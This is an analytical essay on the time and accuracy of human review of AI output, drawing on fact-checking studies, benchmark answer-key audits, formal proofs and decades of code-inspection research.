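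*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of whether experts can find the errors in a report. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where she had published a peer-reviewed first-author paper. AI wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose three of the six to check. The researchers selected 40 claims per report, favouring important and risky ones. The specialists had to check these claims against the wider literature and not just the cited source, which may be outdated or disputed.

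A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had planted an error in four-fifths of these, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The rest were correct. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

This is worse than it sounds, because someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. If the specialists accepted all the correct claims, they caught 51% of the planted errors, and if they rejected all the correct claims, they caught 76%. The true figure should lie between these two, probably nearer 51%, because the correct claims were narrow and had explicit citations.

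The specialists did much better with help from AI agents. In four further rounds, the agents challenged existing verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are more reliable as auditors than as unaided checkers. This seems right, but some of the gain must come from the agents' searching and the extra attention each disputed claim received. It isn't clear how much better an expert would do with only the extra time.

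Few studies seem to have measured how long this work takes. Huang and colleagues write that a single claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds of claims, but they are describing hard cases, not the average. The studies of book and story summaries offer better measurements, though for an easier task.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer receives a 5,000-word AI report with 60 cited claims. Reading it at 238 words a minute takes 21 minutes. Assume she also needs 3 minutes to check each claim, which is between the times per clause and per claim in the two summary studies. Checking all the claims then takes 180 minutes, so the whole review takes 3 hours 21 minutes, and reading takes up about a tenth of that.

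| Time per claim | Checking 60 claims | Total with reading | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 s (median per clause, Krishna and colleagues) | 41 min | 1 h 2 min | 12 min |
| 3 min (assumed) | 3 h | 3 h 21 min | 40 min |
| 5.4 min (average, Kim and colleagues) | 5 h 24 min | 5 h 45 min | 69 min |

The first and last rows are based on the speed of people who were checking against one text, which they had read or could get to know as they worked. A reviewer of a research report may have to navigate a new document for every claim. An average reader gets through about 700 words in 3 minutes. Three minutes is enough time to open a source, search for a number and read the paragraphs around it, but not to find out whether the study behind the number was sound.

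The 60 claims might cite 30 different scientific papers. If each has 5,900 words, the average length in one of the datasets that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, reading all of them once takes more than 12 hours. If 20 of the claims cite two sources instead of one, she has 20 more checks to do, which add an hour at 3 minutes each. These figures exclude claims without a citation, for which she would have to find a source herself.

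The time is also a poor guide to how many errors remain. If 6 of the 60 claims are false and the reviewer detects errors at the same rate as the unaided specialists, she will find 3 to 5 of them.

She could save two hours by checking only 20 claims, which would bring the review down to 1 hour 21 minutes. But if the report contains a single false claim, a random sample of 20 will miss it two times out of three. Choosing the riskiest claims, as Huang and colleagues did, should improve her odds of catching it if she can tell from the report which claims are risky.

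## Short expert answers that take long to check

One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions for testing AI systems, is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a single number. A reviewer can read the question and answer in seconds, but unless she knows bird anatomy, she may need hours to find a published description of the bone, if one exists.

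Short expert answers are all about the same length, so their length doesn't indicate how long they will take to check. In the formula T = a × L^b, where T is review time and L is length, differences in T come almost entirely from a, which depends on the material and the reviewer.

### Permission to skip the check

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the question set. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each with a short answer and a written solution. A program first put every question to several leading AI models and rejected those the models could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the remaining questions, about 13,000, and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews. The organisers and some of the best reviewers made the final selection.

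Reviewers were instructed to check whether the answer made sense, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The instructions included an estimate of 3 to 5 minutes for an average review. Phan and colleagues report no measured times.

Reviewers could spend more than five minutes on a question, even an hour, and could mark it "unsure" if the answer did not convince them. They did not have to establish that the answer was right, probably because that would have taken too long. Reviewing 13,000 questions once takes 650 to 1,080 hours at 3 to 5 minutes each, and 6,500 hours at half an hour each.

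### How many answers were wrong

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific literature compared the official answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the first figure as about 29%. A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because papers contain mistakes too and some contributors based questions on their own experiments.

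Phan and colleagues had run two audits of their own before they released the questions. Each time, experts from American research universities examined a sample of 200 questions, and the contributors could respond to any objection. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems. In the second, experts still disputed 15.4% of the answers, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 10% and 20%. Phan and colleagues later followed a proposal by FutureHouse and had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues consider this second way of counting close to FutureHouse's.

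Their argument probably explains part of the gap between 18% and 29%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the matter, and a lone auditor who missed it would have wrongly rejected the answer. However, contributors had a reason to defend their questions, because accepted ones could earn them prize money and co-authorship. Even an 18% error rate is high for an answer key.

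It is tempting to blame the five-minute rule for these errors, but it did not cause them by itself. The contributors wrote the wrong answers, and the AI filter then made them more common. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes. Suppose, with an invented error rate, that 3% of the roughly 70,000 submissions to the filter had a wrong official answer and that all of these passed. They would number 2,100, or 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. (Some submissions were probably repeated attempts at the same question, so this is only an illustration.)

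The rule let reviewers approve questions without catching these errors. We can't tell how many errors a stricter rule would have caught, because no group of reviewers worked under one. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. After publication, they offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, but they do not report how long the students took.

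A much more thorough check still left many questions open. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several AI models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then made the decision, accepting an item only if there was positive evidence that the question and answer were correct. For flawed items that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them.

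| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some items in the middle row needed changes only to the rationale, so not all of them had wrong answers. Some items remained uncertain because the team repaired questions only in mathematics and a few sciences, and others because experts disagreed or the team lacked the right specialist. Zhai and colleagues do not report how many hours the work took, so we can't calculate the time spent per verified answer.

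### Time does not replace expertise

GPQA is a better test of how much extra time helps. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. They gave the questions to experts, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field, and to highly skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted access to the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. The experts got 65%.

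With four options, guessing gives an expected score of 25%. If someone knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest, their expected score is p + (1 − p)/4. The 34% scored after half an hour of searching therefore corresponds to knowing about one answer in eight (p = 0.12), and the experts' 65% corresponds to knowing more than half (p = 0.53).

The contributors designed the questions to resist web searches, so the result overstates how much non-experts struggle with ordinary questions. The non-experts also had to find the answer themselves, whereas a reviewer of AI output already has an answer and often an explanation. These may help her, but a confident explanation may also mislead her. *Sanity Checks* gives a time only for the non-experts, so the figures can't show how many minutes an expert saves.

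Still, they suggest that an employer can't make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise by giving her an extra half hour. Errors become harder to find as AI answers improve. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the 198 hardest questions, which leaves about seven wrong answers. A reviewer without an answer key who spent half an hour on each question would need 99 hours to check them all, and a non-expert would probably reject many correct answers.

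Checking can be fast when the checker doesn't have to find the evidence. For *AgentHop* (2026), a set of questions whose answers require following citations from one scientific paper to another, auditors checked each item using a file in which GPT-5.4 had broken the answer down into separate claims. The software timed each check from the moment the item appeared to the verdict. After the team excluded times that did not seem to reflect continuous work, the median over 1,017 checks was 88 seconds and the mean was 97. The median for individual auditors ranged from 56 to 211 seconds.

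The team credits the file with much of the speed. But as with OpenAI's joined summaries, a reviewer who relies on such a file may repeat its mistakes. The auditors' speed was not systematically related to the severity of their verdicts, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show what share of the errors they caught.

### Refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematical proofs with short conclusions can also take very long to check. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results, according to the mathematics blog experimentalmath.info. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned it to twelve referees, who reported in 2003 that they were "99%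 certain" it was correct.

The missing 1% reflected what the referees could not check. They had to establish that the programs did what the proof needed, which rerunning them would not have shown. Szpiro (2003) explains in *Does the proof stack up?* that the referees could not inspect all the code with its inputs and outputs, so they tested it for consistency and reconstructed the reasoning behind each step. Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* recounts that they checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to verify everything. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

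These are elapsed times, and there seems to be no record of how many hours the referees worked. If each of the twelve had spent one day a month on the proof for four years, the review would have taken 576 working days. At one day a week, it would have taken about 2,500. By comparison, an average reader would need seven hours to read 250 pages of ordinary prose at 400 words a page.

The "99%" is also hard to interpret. It is the panel's judgment of its own work, not the share of errors it caught, since nobody knew how many errors there were. A later check by computer confirmed the result.

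### Letting a computer check the steps

Hales started a project in response to the referees' verdict to write the proof in a form that a computer could check completely. His team finished in 2014 and described the work in a 2017 paper, *Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A program called a proof assistant checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI uses, does this checking with a small core program. People have to trust that core, but not the AI system or the much larger program that produced the proof.

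A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true no longer has to read the steps of the proof, but she still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. This requires checking the definitions the statement uses, and the definitions those depend on, until she reaches a library she already trusts. She also has to check which assumptions the proof uses. Lean can list them, and the list shows whether the author left a gap marked to be proved later.

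The definitions need the most care, because the computer can't check whether they match what the author meant. Suppose the formal definition of a sphere packing accidentally covered only regular arrangements in which the same pattern repeats throughout space. The computer would then accept a valid proof of a much easier theorem, which Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1831. A reviewer could catch this mistake by reading a few lines of definitions, but might read thousands of lines of proof without noticing it.

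If a formal proof becomes ten times as long but the statement, definitions and assumptions stay the same, the person has no more to read. Review time therefore doesn't grow with the length of the proof itself (the length exponent is zero), and the review is no less thorough. Formal checking doesn't help much with a theory that introduces pages of new definitions. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true, or whether the method is new, also still has to read an explanation of the proof.

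Formal proofs reduce how much people have to read, but they used to take far more work to write. Cambridge University Press notes that a formal proof must fill in much more detail than one written for people, and that the Kepler project occupied a large team for many years. AI systems may now be able to do much of this work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that an unreleased model had taken about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Neither figure measures how long experts spent checking the result.

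### Hundreds of AI-written proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive public service. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

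The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure counts only faults found within a day, so it is not an estimate of the error rate.

There seems to be no record of how many hours experts have spent checking the release. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of expert review, but this is again elapsed time, not hours of work. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of these have no formal proof. At an assumed 40 hours each, checking them would take roughly 8,640 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for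 one person. The work would have to be divided among specialists in many fields, and some proofs would take much longer than 40 hours.

For the other 156 or so, checking that the formal statements match the claims might take an hour each, or about four weeks in total. The one-hour figure is also an assumption, and it would be too low for results that depend on many new definitions.

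## Code inspection experiments: lines per hour and defects found

Most programs have no formal specification that a computer could check them against, so companies still rely on people to read code. Researchers have studied this work since the 1970s, and some recorded both how many lines reviewers read per hour and how many defects they found. Two common guidelines from this research limit reviewers to 200 lines an hour and to 200 to 400 lines in a sitting of 60 to 90 minutes.

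### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). People with assigned roles examine a design or code together and sort the errors they find into categories, so that the organisation can make fewer of them in future. According to Jason Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Fagan went through 800 iterations before settling on a procedure for up to 250 lines at a time.

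*Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, published by Cohen's company, Smart Bear, reports that formal inspections take an average of nine hours per 200 lines of code, with three to six participants. If that is the total for all participants, each person spends 1.5 to 3 hours, or covers 67 to 133 lines an hour. Smart Bear sells software that competes with formal inspections, so it has a reason to make them look slow.

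IBM's 1977 manual for customers, *Inspections in Application Development*, tells each site to adapt the company's time estimates to local conditions.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, report that changing the size of the team or the number and order of sessions made no significant difference to defect detection, but some combinations greatly increased the elapsed time. Much of the variation between inspections remained unexplained, so the researchers looked for causes outside the structure of the process.

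### The Cisco study

The limit of 200 to 400 lines comes from a study that Smart Bear ran at Cisco Systems and finished in May 2006. For ten months, according to the company's summary on the website CM Crossroads, 50 developers of a teleconferencing product reviewed every code change before it entered the shared code. They used Smart Bear's own review tool, which recorded lines, person-hours and defects. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines.

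These totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum that Smart Bear later recommended. A few enormous changes may account for this. The company also counts every line in a file, including comments and blank lines, as Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* covers the full chapter on the study. Smart Bear defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer comment counts as much as a fix for a crash. The company didn't fully trust the defect records in its tool, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects from the reviewers' discussions. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

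Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Those who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer than average in 87% of cases. Reviewers found the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines, often several times the average. Smart Bear's white paper describes the number found per line as almost zero in changes of more than 400 lines.

Smart Bear concludes that reviewers become less effective when they read too much or too fast. This is plausible, but the number of defects found per line also depends on how many the code contained. A 2,000-line change that mostly renames things is quick to read and may contain little to correct, so even a careful review of it would look like a hasty review of too much code. Small changes also produce high defect rates by chance, since a single defect in a 20-line change counts as 50 per 1,000 lines.

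Some of the study's findings are hard to reconcile. It found no link between the size of a change and the number of lines reviewers read per hour, and it found that reviewers discover about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change. But the number of defects found per hour equals the number found per line times the lines read per hour. If reviewers read large changes at the same pace and find far fewer defects per line, they must also find fewer per hour. The evidence for a constant hourly rate is also weak. It is that 94% of reviews had a rate below 20 defects an hour, but that group includes every review in which the reviewer found nothing.

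The comparison with formal inspections is weaker still. Smart Bear claims that its reviews found just as many defects as formal inspections and took 6.5 hours less, or at most a fifth of the time. As Conley points out, nobody did formal inspections at Cisco during the study, so the comparison relies on results from other projects. The two time savings also disagree if both refer to the average inspection of nine hours, because saving 6.5 hours leaves 2.5, which is 28% of nine rather than a fifth. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that leaving out the reading and meeting phases saved four hours and other features of the tool saved another 2.5, so the 6.5 hours may be a sum of estimates for the steps that the tool replaces.

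In about 15% of the reviews, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found almost no defects in these changes. Smart Bear believes that programmers noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, and reports that reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. The low defect count fits both explanations, and reviewers who argue may still miss many defects. Coding agents usually describe their own changes, and a convincing description may also make reviewers less critical. Researchers could test the two explanations by planting defects in changes with and without notes.

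### Where the 70 to 90% yield comes from

Smart Bear says in its white paper that reviewers who keep to the paper's limits should find 70 to 90% of the defects. The company, which now spells its name SmartBear, repeats the figure on its web page *Best Practices for Code Review*, which ends with an invitation to try its review tool. Neither source gives data for the figure.

The yield is probably an estimate or a figure from elsewhere. The Cisco study could not have measured it by counting defects, because the reviewers were working on real code with an unknown number of defects. The white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are". The yield is also missing from the company's summary on CM Crossroads and from the conclusions that Conley quotes.

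Later accounts present the limits as stricter. In the online textbook *Modern Code Review*, Duerschmid calls them "rigid numerical limits" to how much code people can comprehend. He also cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66 to 75% of the defects detected were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This doesn't support SmartBear's yield, because it doesn't measure what share of the existing defects reviewers found. If most of the code under review came in changes of that size, most of the defects found would be there too, even if reviewers missed nine out of ten.

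### Slower reviews by the same developers

A better test of review speed would separate its effect from that of the reviewer's skill. Careful developers may both read slowly and find many defects, in which case telling a careless developer to slow down might achieve little.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to separate the effect of review rate from the effects of developer ability and other features of the process. They used two sets of data, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers keep records of their own work and review it themselves. They analyzed the data with regression and mixed models, which can account for several programs coming from the same person. With these controls, review rate still had a significant effect on the share of defects removed.

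Developers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from courses in this method, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects developers had introduced in the design phase.

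This is the strongest support for the guideline of 200 lines an hour, because it relates speed to the share of defects found and accounts for the developers' ability. But the developers chose their own pace, so an unrecorded difference between programs could have affected both the pace and the share found. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because defects that never came to light couldn't be counted. The result also doesn't show that 200 is a threshold, or that 250 lines an hour would be much worse.

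These developers were checking their own code, which is the biggest difference from reviewing AI output. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, which should save time, but someone who misunderstood the task while writing the program may misunderstand it again while reviewing it. Someone reviewing an AI system's code has to work out its purpose first, and may need to read more slowly to reach the same yield.

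### Fatigue within a session

Smart Bear's advice to stop reviewing after an hour is partly derived from two other limits. In its summary on CM Crossroads, Smart Bear argues that people should review no more than 400 lines at once and no faster than 400 lines an hour, so they should not review for more than an hour. The time limit is therefore only as reliable as the other two.

*Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs*, a blog post, traces the limit of 60 to 90 minutes to older studies from 1991, 2000 and 2002. In the 2000 study, by Alastair Dunsmore, reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes at first, but their progress suddenly slowed after around 60 minutes, according to a chapter in *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010).

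Reviewers may find fewer defects after an hour because they are tired, or because they have already found most of the defects they are able to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of code has ten defects and a reviewer would never notice three of them. If she finds one every ten minutes, after an hour she has found six and can find only one more, so her rate will fall even if she isn't tired. A break will help if she is tired, but if she has run out of defects she can see, the employer needs a different reviewer. Giving her new code after an hour would show which explanation is right, because her rate should recover unless she is tired.

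### Experiments with planted defects

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers do better when a change is split into separate parts. The researchers planted defects, so the yield can be calculated. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. To learn the code, they all first added three features to a small Java game of about 3,000 lines.

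They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, which contained three functional defects. The change gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies elsewhere in the code. Half the participants received the change as one pull request, and half received it split into two. Participants had no time limit and worked wherever they liked. The researchers timed the reviews from screen recordings, leaving out breaks.

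| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False positives | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |

Each group of 14 could have found 42 defects in total, three per person. The differences in time, defects found and suggestions were not statistically significant. Reviewers reported fewer false positives (defects that weren't real) with two pull requests (p = 0.03). Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting changes for this reason, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. With six independent tests, at least one would reach that level by chance about 17% of the time, so the result needs to be replicated.

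The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful difference in review time. Given the spread of times in each group, splitting changes could plausibly save more than five minutes or add nearly four. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues summarise, students did better on review tasks with split changes and took about the same time.

The results are more informative about SmartBear's promised yield. Reviewers in the two groups combined read about 435 lines an hour, within the company's limit of 500, and covered far fewer than 400 lines in much less than an hour. By SmartBear's rules, they should have found 70 to 90% of the defects, but they found 44%, and only one person found all three. Many of the reviewers were students, and three planted defects are too few to represent ordinary programming mistakes, but the gap is large.

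The participants in this experiment found just under six defects an hour, which is close to Dunsmore's one every ten minutes and well below the 15 an hour in the Cisco study. Much of that gap probably comes from the definition of a defect, since Smart Bear counted anything that led to a change in the code. If we count suggested improvements too, the participants made about ten useful comments an hour. A company that compares its own rate with a published one should check what the published rate includes.

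The experiment kept the length of the code the same, so it can't show how yield varies with the length of a change. For that, di Biase and colleagues point to an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in which reviewers were significantly more effective on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Working memory may be part of the reason. To notice that an edit in one file breaks something in another, a reviewer has to remember the first file while reading the second, and a longer change gives her more to remember. The order of the files could then matter too. Baum and colleagues had earlier proposed a theory of the best order, but di Biase and colleagues used GitHub's default order, so their results can't confirm it.

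How reviewers divide their time also seems to affect how quickly they find defects. In an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues in 2006, reviewers typically read all of the code once before examining individual lines. Those who spent too little time on this first reading took longer to find the defects, and a second team got the same result in 2012.

No published experiment seems to have timed people reviewing AI-written code that contained a known number of planted defects. The yields from these older studies are therefore the best available guide, but AI systems' mistakes may be easier or harder to see than people's.

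### Reviewing a change of 1,000 lines

Suppose a coding agent submits a change of 1,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, the review takes five hours. If sessions last at most 90 minutes, the reviewer needs four, for example of 75 minutes and 250 lines each. At two sessions a day, she needs at least two days to finish, plus a few minutes at the start of each session to remember where she was.

| Review rate | Time per line | Active review time | Sessions of at most 90 min |
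|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 18 s | 5 h | 4 |
| 300 lines an hour | 12 s | 3 h 20 min | 3 |
| 400 lines an hour | 9 s | 2 h 30 min | 2 |
| 500 lines an hour | 7 s | 2 h | 2 |

Reviewing at the fastest of these rates instead of the slowest saves three hours, but nobody knows how many more defects the slower review would find. Kemerer and Paulk's result suggests that the slow review would find a little over half of the defects. If the change contains 20, as many as nine could remain after five hours of careful reading. A second reviewer would find some of those, but fewer than if the two reviewers missed defects independently, because some defects are hard for everyone to see.

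At the guideline rate of 200 lines an hour, the 400-line change in the earlier example would take two hours to review instead of 40 minutes, raising the review ratio from 0.13 to 0.4.

All these calculations assume a length exponent b of 1, because at a recommended rate of r lines an hour, reviewing L lines takes T = L / r hours. The advice is therefore to spend time in proportion to length, which reviewers may not do. If a reviewer spent the recommended 30 minutes on 100 lines but her time grew with an exponent of 0.5, she would finish the 1,000 lines in 95 minutes instead of five hours, at a pace of 632 lines an hour.

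It is less clear how review time actually grows with the length of a change. The Cisco study found no link between reviewers' pace and length. If that is right, review time grows on average in proportion to length, and b is about 1. But reviewers at Cisco took very different times over the same code, and variation that large could hide a moderate trend.

The experiment with split changes provides a second, rougher estimate. Reviewing a change as two separate, equal halves should take 2^(1 − b) times as long as reviewing it whole. The participants with two pull requests took 94% as long as the others, which gives an exponent b of about 1.1. Because there were few participants, the data are compatible with any exponent from about 0.7 to 1.7. The method also biases the estimate upward, because the same person reviewed both halves and could use what she learned from the first when reading the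 second.

SmartBear recommends spending at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line, because one line can affect the whole program. For very small changes, then, the recommended time is not proportional to the number of lines. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 33 lines in five minutes. Di Biase and colleagues cite a study in which the median pull request changed 20 lines, so a reviewer who follows this advice would spend the same five minutes on more than half of such requests.

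## Company code review as AI writes more of the code

In an inspection experiment, researchers give every participant the same change and time the reading. Company logs cover far more reviews, and the changes are real, but most logs record only elapsed time. Since 2025, AI has started writing most of the new code at some companies. Their logs show how review changed when the amount of code grew faster than the number of reviewers, but it is much harder to find out how many minutes the reviewers spent reading.

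### Three measures at Meta

Meta is an exception because it logs reading time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* defines three measures for the review of a diff, Meta's name for a pull request. *TimeSpent* is the time reviewers spend looking at the diff in the review tool, so it is close to active review time. *TimeInReview* is the elapsed time the diff spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, excluding time when the author is making corrections. *WallClock* is the total time from when the author publishes the diff until the review closes, including corrections.

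In late 2024, Meta used these measures in a randomised trial of a tool meant to save authors work. When a reviewer asked for a correction, GPT-4o wrote the corrected code and the tool displayed it below the reviewer's comment. The control group had no AI fixes. Reviews took longer with the fixes, so Meta withdrew the tool and ran another trial in which reviewers saw a fix only if they expanded it. The table gives the change in each measure compared with the control group.

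| | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSpent | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| TimeInReview | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| WallClock | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

The paper's running text gives the increase in TimeSpent as 5.5%, with the same p-value as for TimeInReview. This is probably a copying error.

Engineers told Meta that they felt they had to check the AI's code before accepting a diff, and reviews took longer when the AI tool displayed more fixes. Because Meta assigned the tool at random, this is good evidence that extra AI output adds to reviewers' active time, even when the output is meant for someone else. Meta doesn't publish the average review time in minutes, but if it were 10 minutes, the tool would have added 40 seconds.

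Collapsing the fixes seems to have removed most of the extra work, but the evidence is weaker than Meta suggests. The remaining change in TimeSpent was not statistically significant (p = 0.66), but the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4% to a rise of 7%, so an increase as large as the original one is still possible. Authors applied a fix after about 11% of the comments that called for one, whether or not reviewers had seen it, so the reviewers' checking had no visible effect on how many fixes authors used. Meta didn't measure whether the checking kept bad fixes out of the code.

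Reviewers clearly spent more time reading, but WallClock rose by 3.0%, which may be chance. A company that logged only WallClock could easily have missed the problem.

### Do small changes merge sooner?

Many software projects ask for small changes, partly in the belief that they get through review faster. Google's guidance, for example, is that 100 lines is a reasonable size and 1,000 is too large. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, tested this belief on 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. They conclude that size and time to merge are unrelated, both in these pull requests and in about 400,000 reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator.

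Their GitHub figures do show a weak relationship, though. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger pull request always takes longer to merge and 0 if size makes no difference. It was 0.26 overall and ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. If the ranks behave like those of two normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.26 means that the larger of two randomly chosen pull requests takes longer to merge 59% of the time, so size doesn't help an author much in predicting when her change will merge.

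Other researchers have found an effect of size. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2015), who concluded from GitHub data that shorter pull requests go through faster, and Kononenko and colleagues (2018), who found a statistically significant effect of size in 1,475 pull requests to one Shopify project. The dispute is partly about wording, because even a weak correlation is statistically significant in a large sample, so one team can report it as an effect while another dismisses it as negligible.

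The studies also time different stages. Jiang and colleagues (2013) found a link between the size of a Linux kernel change and its review time, but no link between size and integration time.

Time to merge can hide even a strong relationship between length and reading time, because most of it is waiting. The median pull request in the GitHub data changed 22 lines, and the median time to merge was 17 hours. At the 200 lines an hour recommended for inspections, a reviewer reads 22 lines in less than 7 minutes. Suppose that reading time is exactly proportional to length and that the rest of the 17 hours is waiting. A change of 220 lines then takes 66 minutes to read and merges after about 18 hours. The length exponent of reading time is 1, but the exponent of time to merge is

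b = ln(18/17) / ln(220/22) ≈ 0.025.

Nobody would notice such a small effect in data where a quarter of the pull requests take more than 82 hours.

Elapsed time can also increase with the length of a change when active review time does not. For example, long changes merge later if reviewers put them off until they have a free afternoon.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed record of code review under growing AI use comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the company paid for coding tools without usage limits. By April 2026, about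 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

Active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, adjusting for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The true effect may be larger or smaller, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

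Reviewers had more code to review, whatever the cause. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At a careful reading pace of 200 lines an hour, one person would have needed roughly 26 hours a month to read each developer's changes once in early 2025, and 63 hours in April 2026, which is over a third of a 160-hour working month. These line counts probably include tests and generated files that a reviewer can skim, so the time needed was lower, but it probably still more than doubled.

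The company met most of the demand with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

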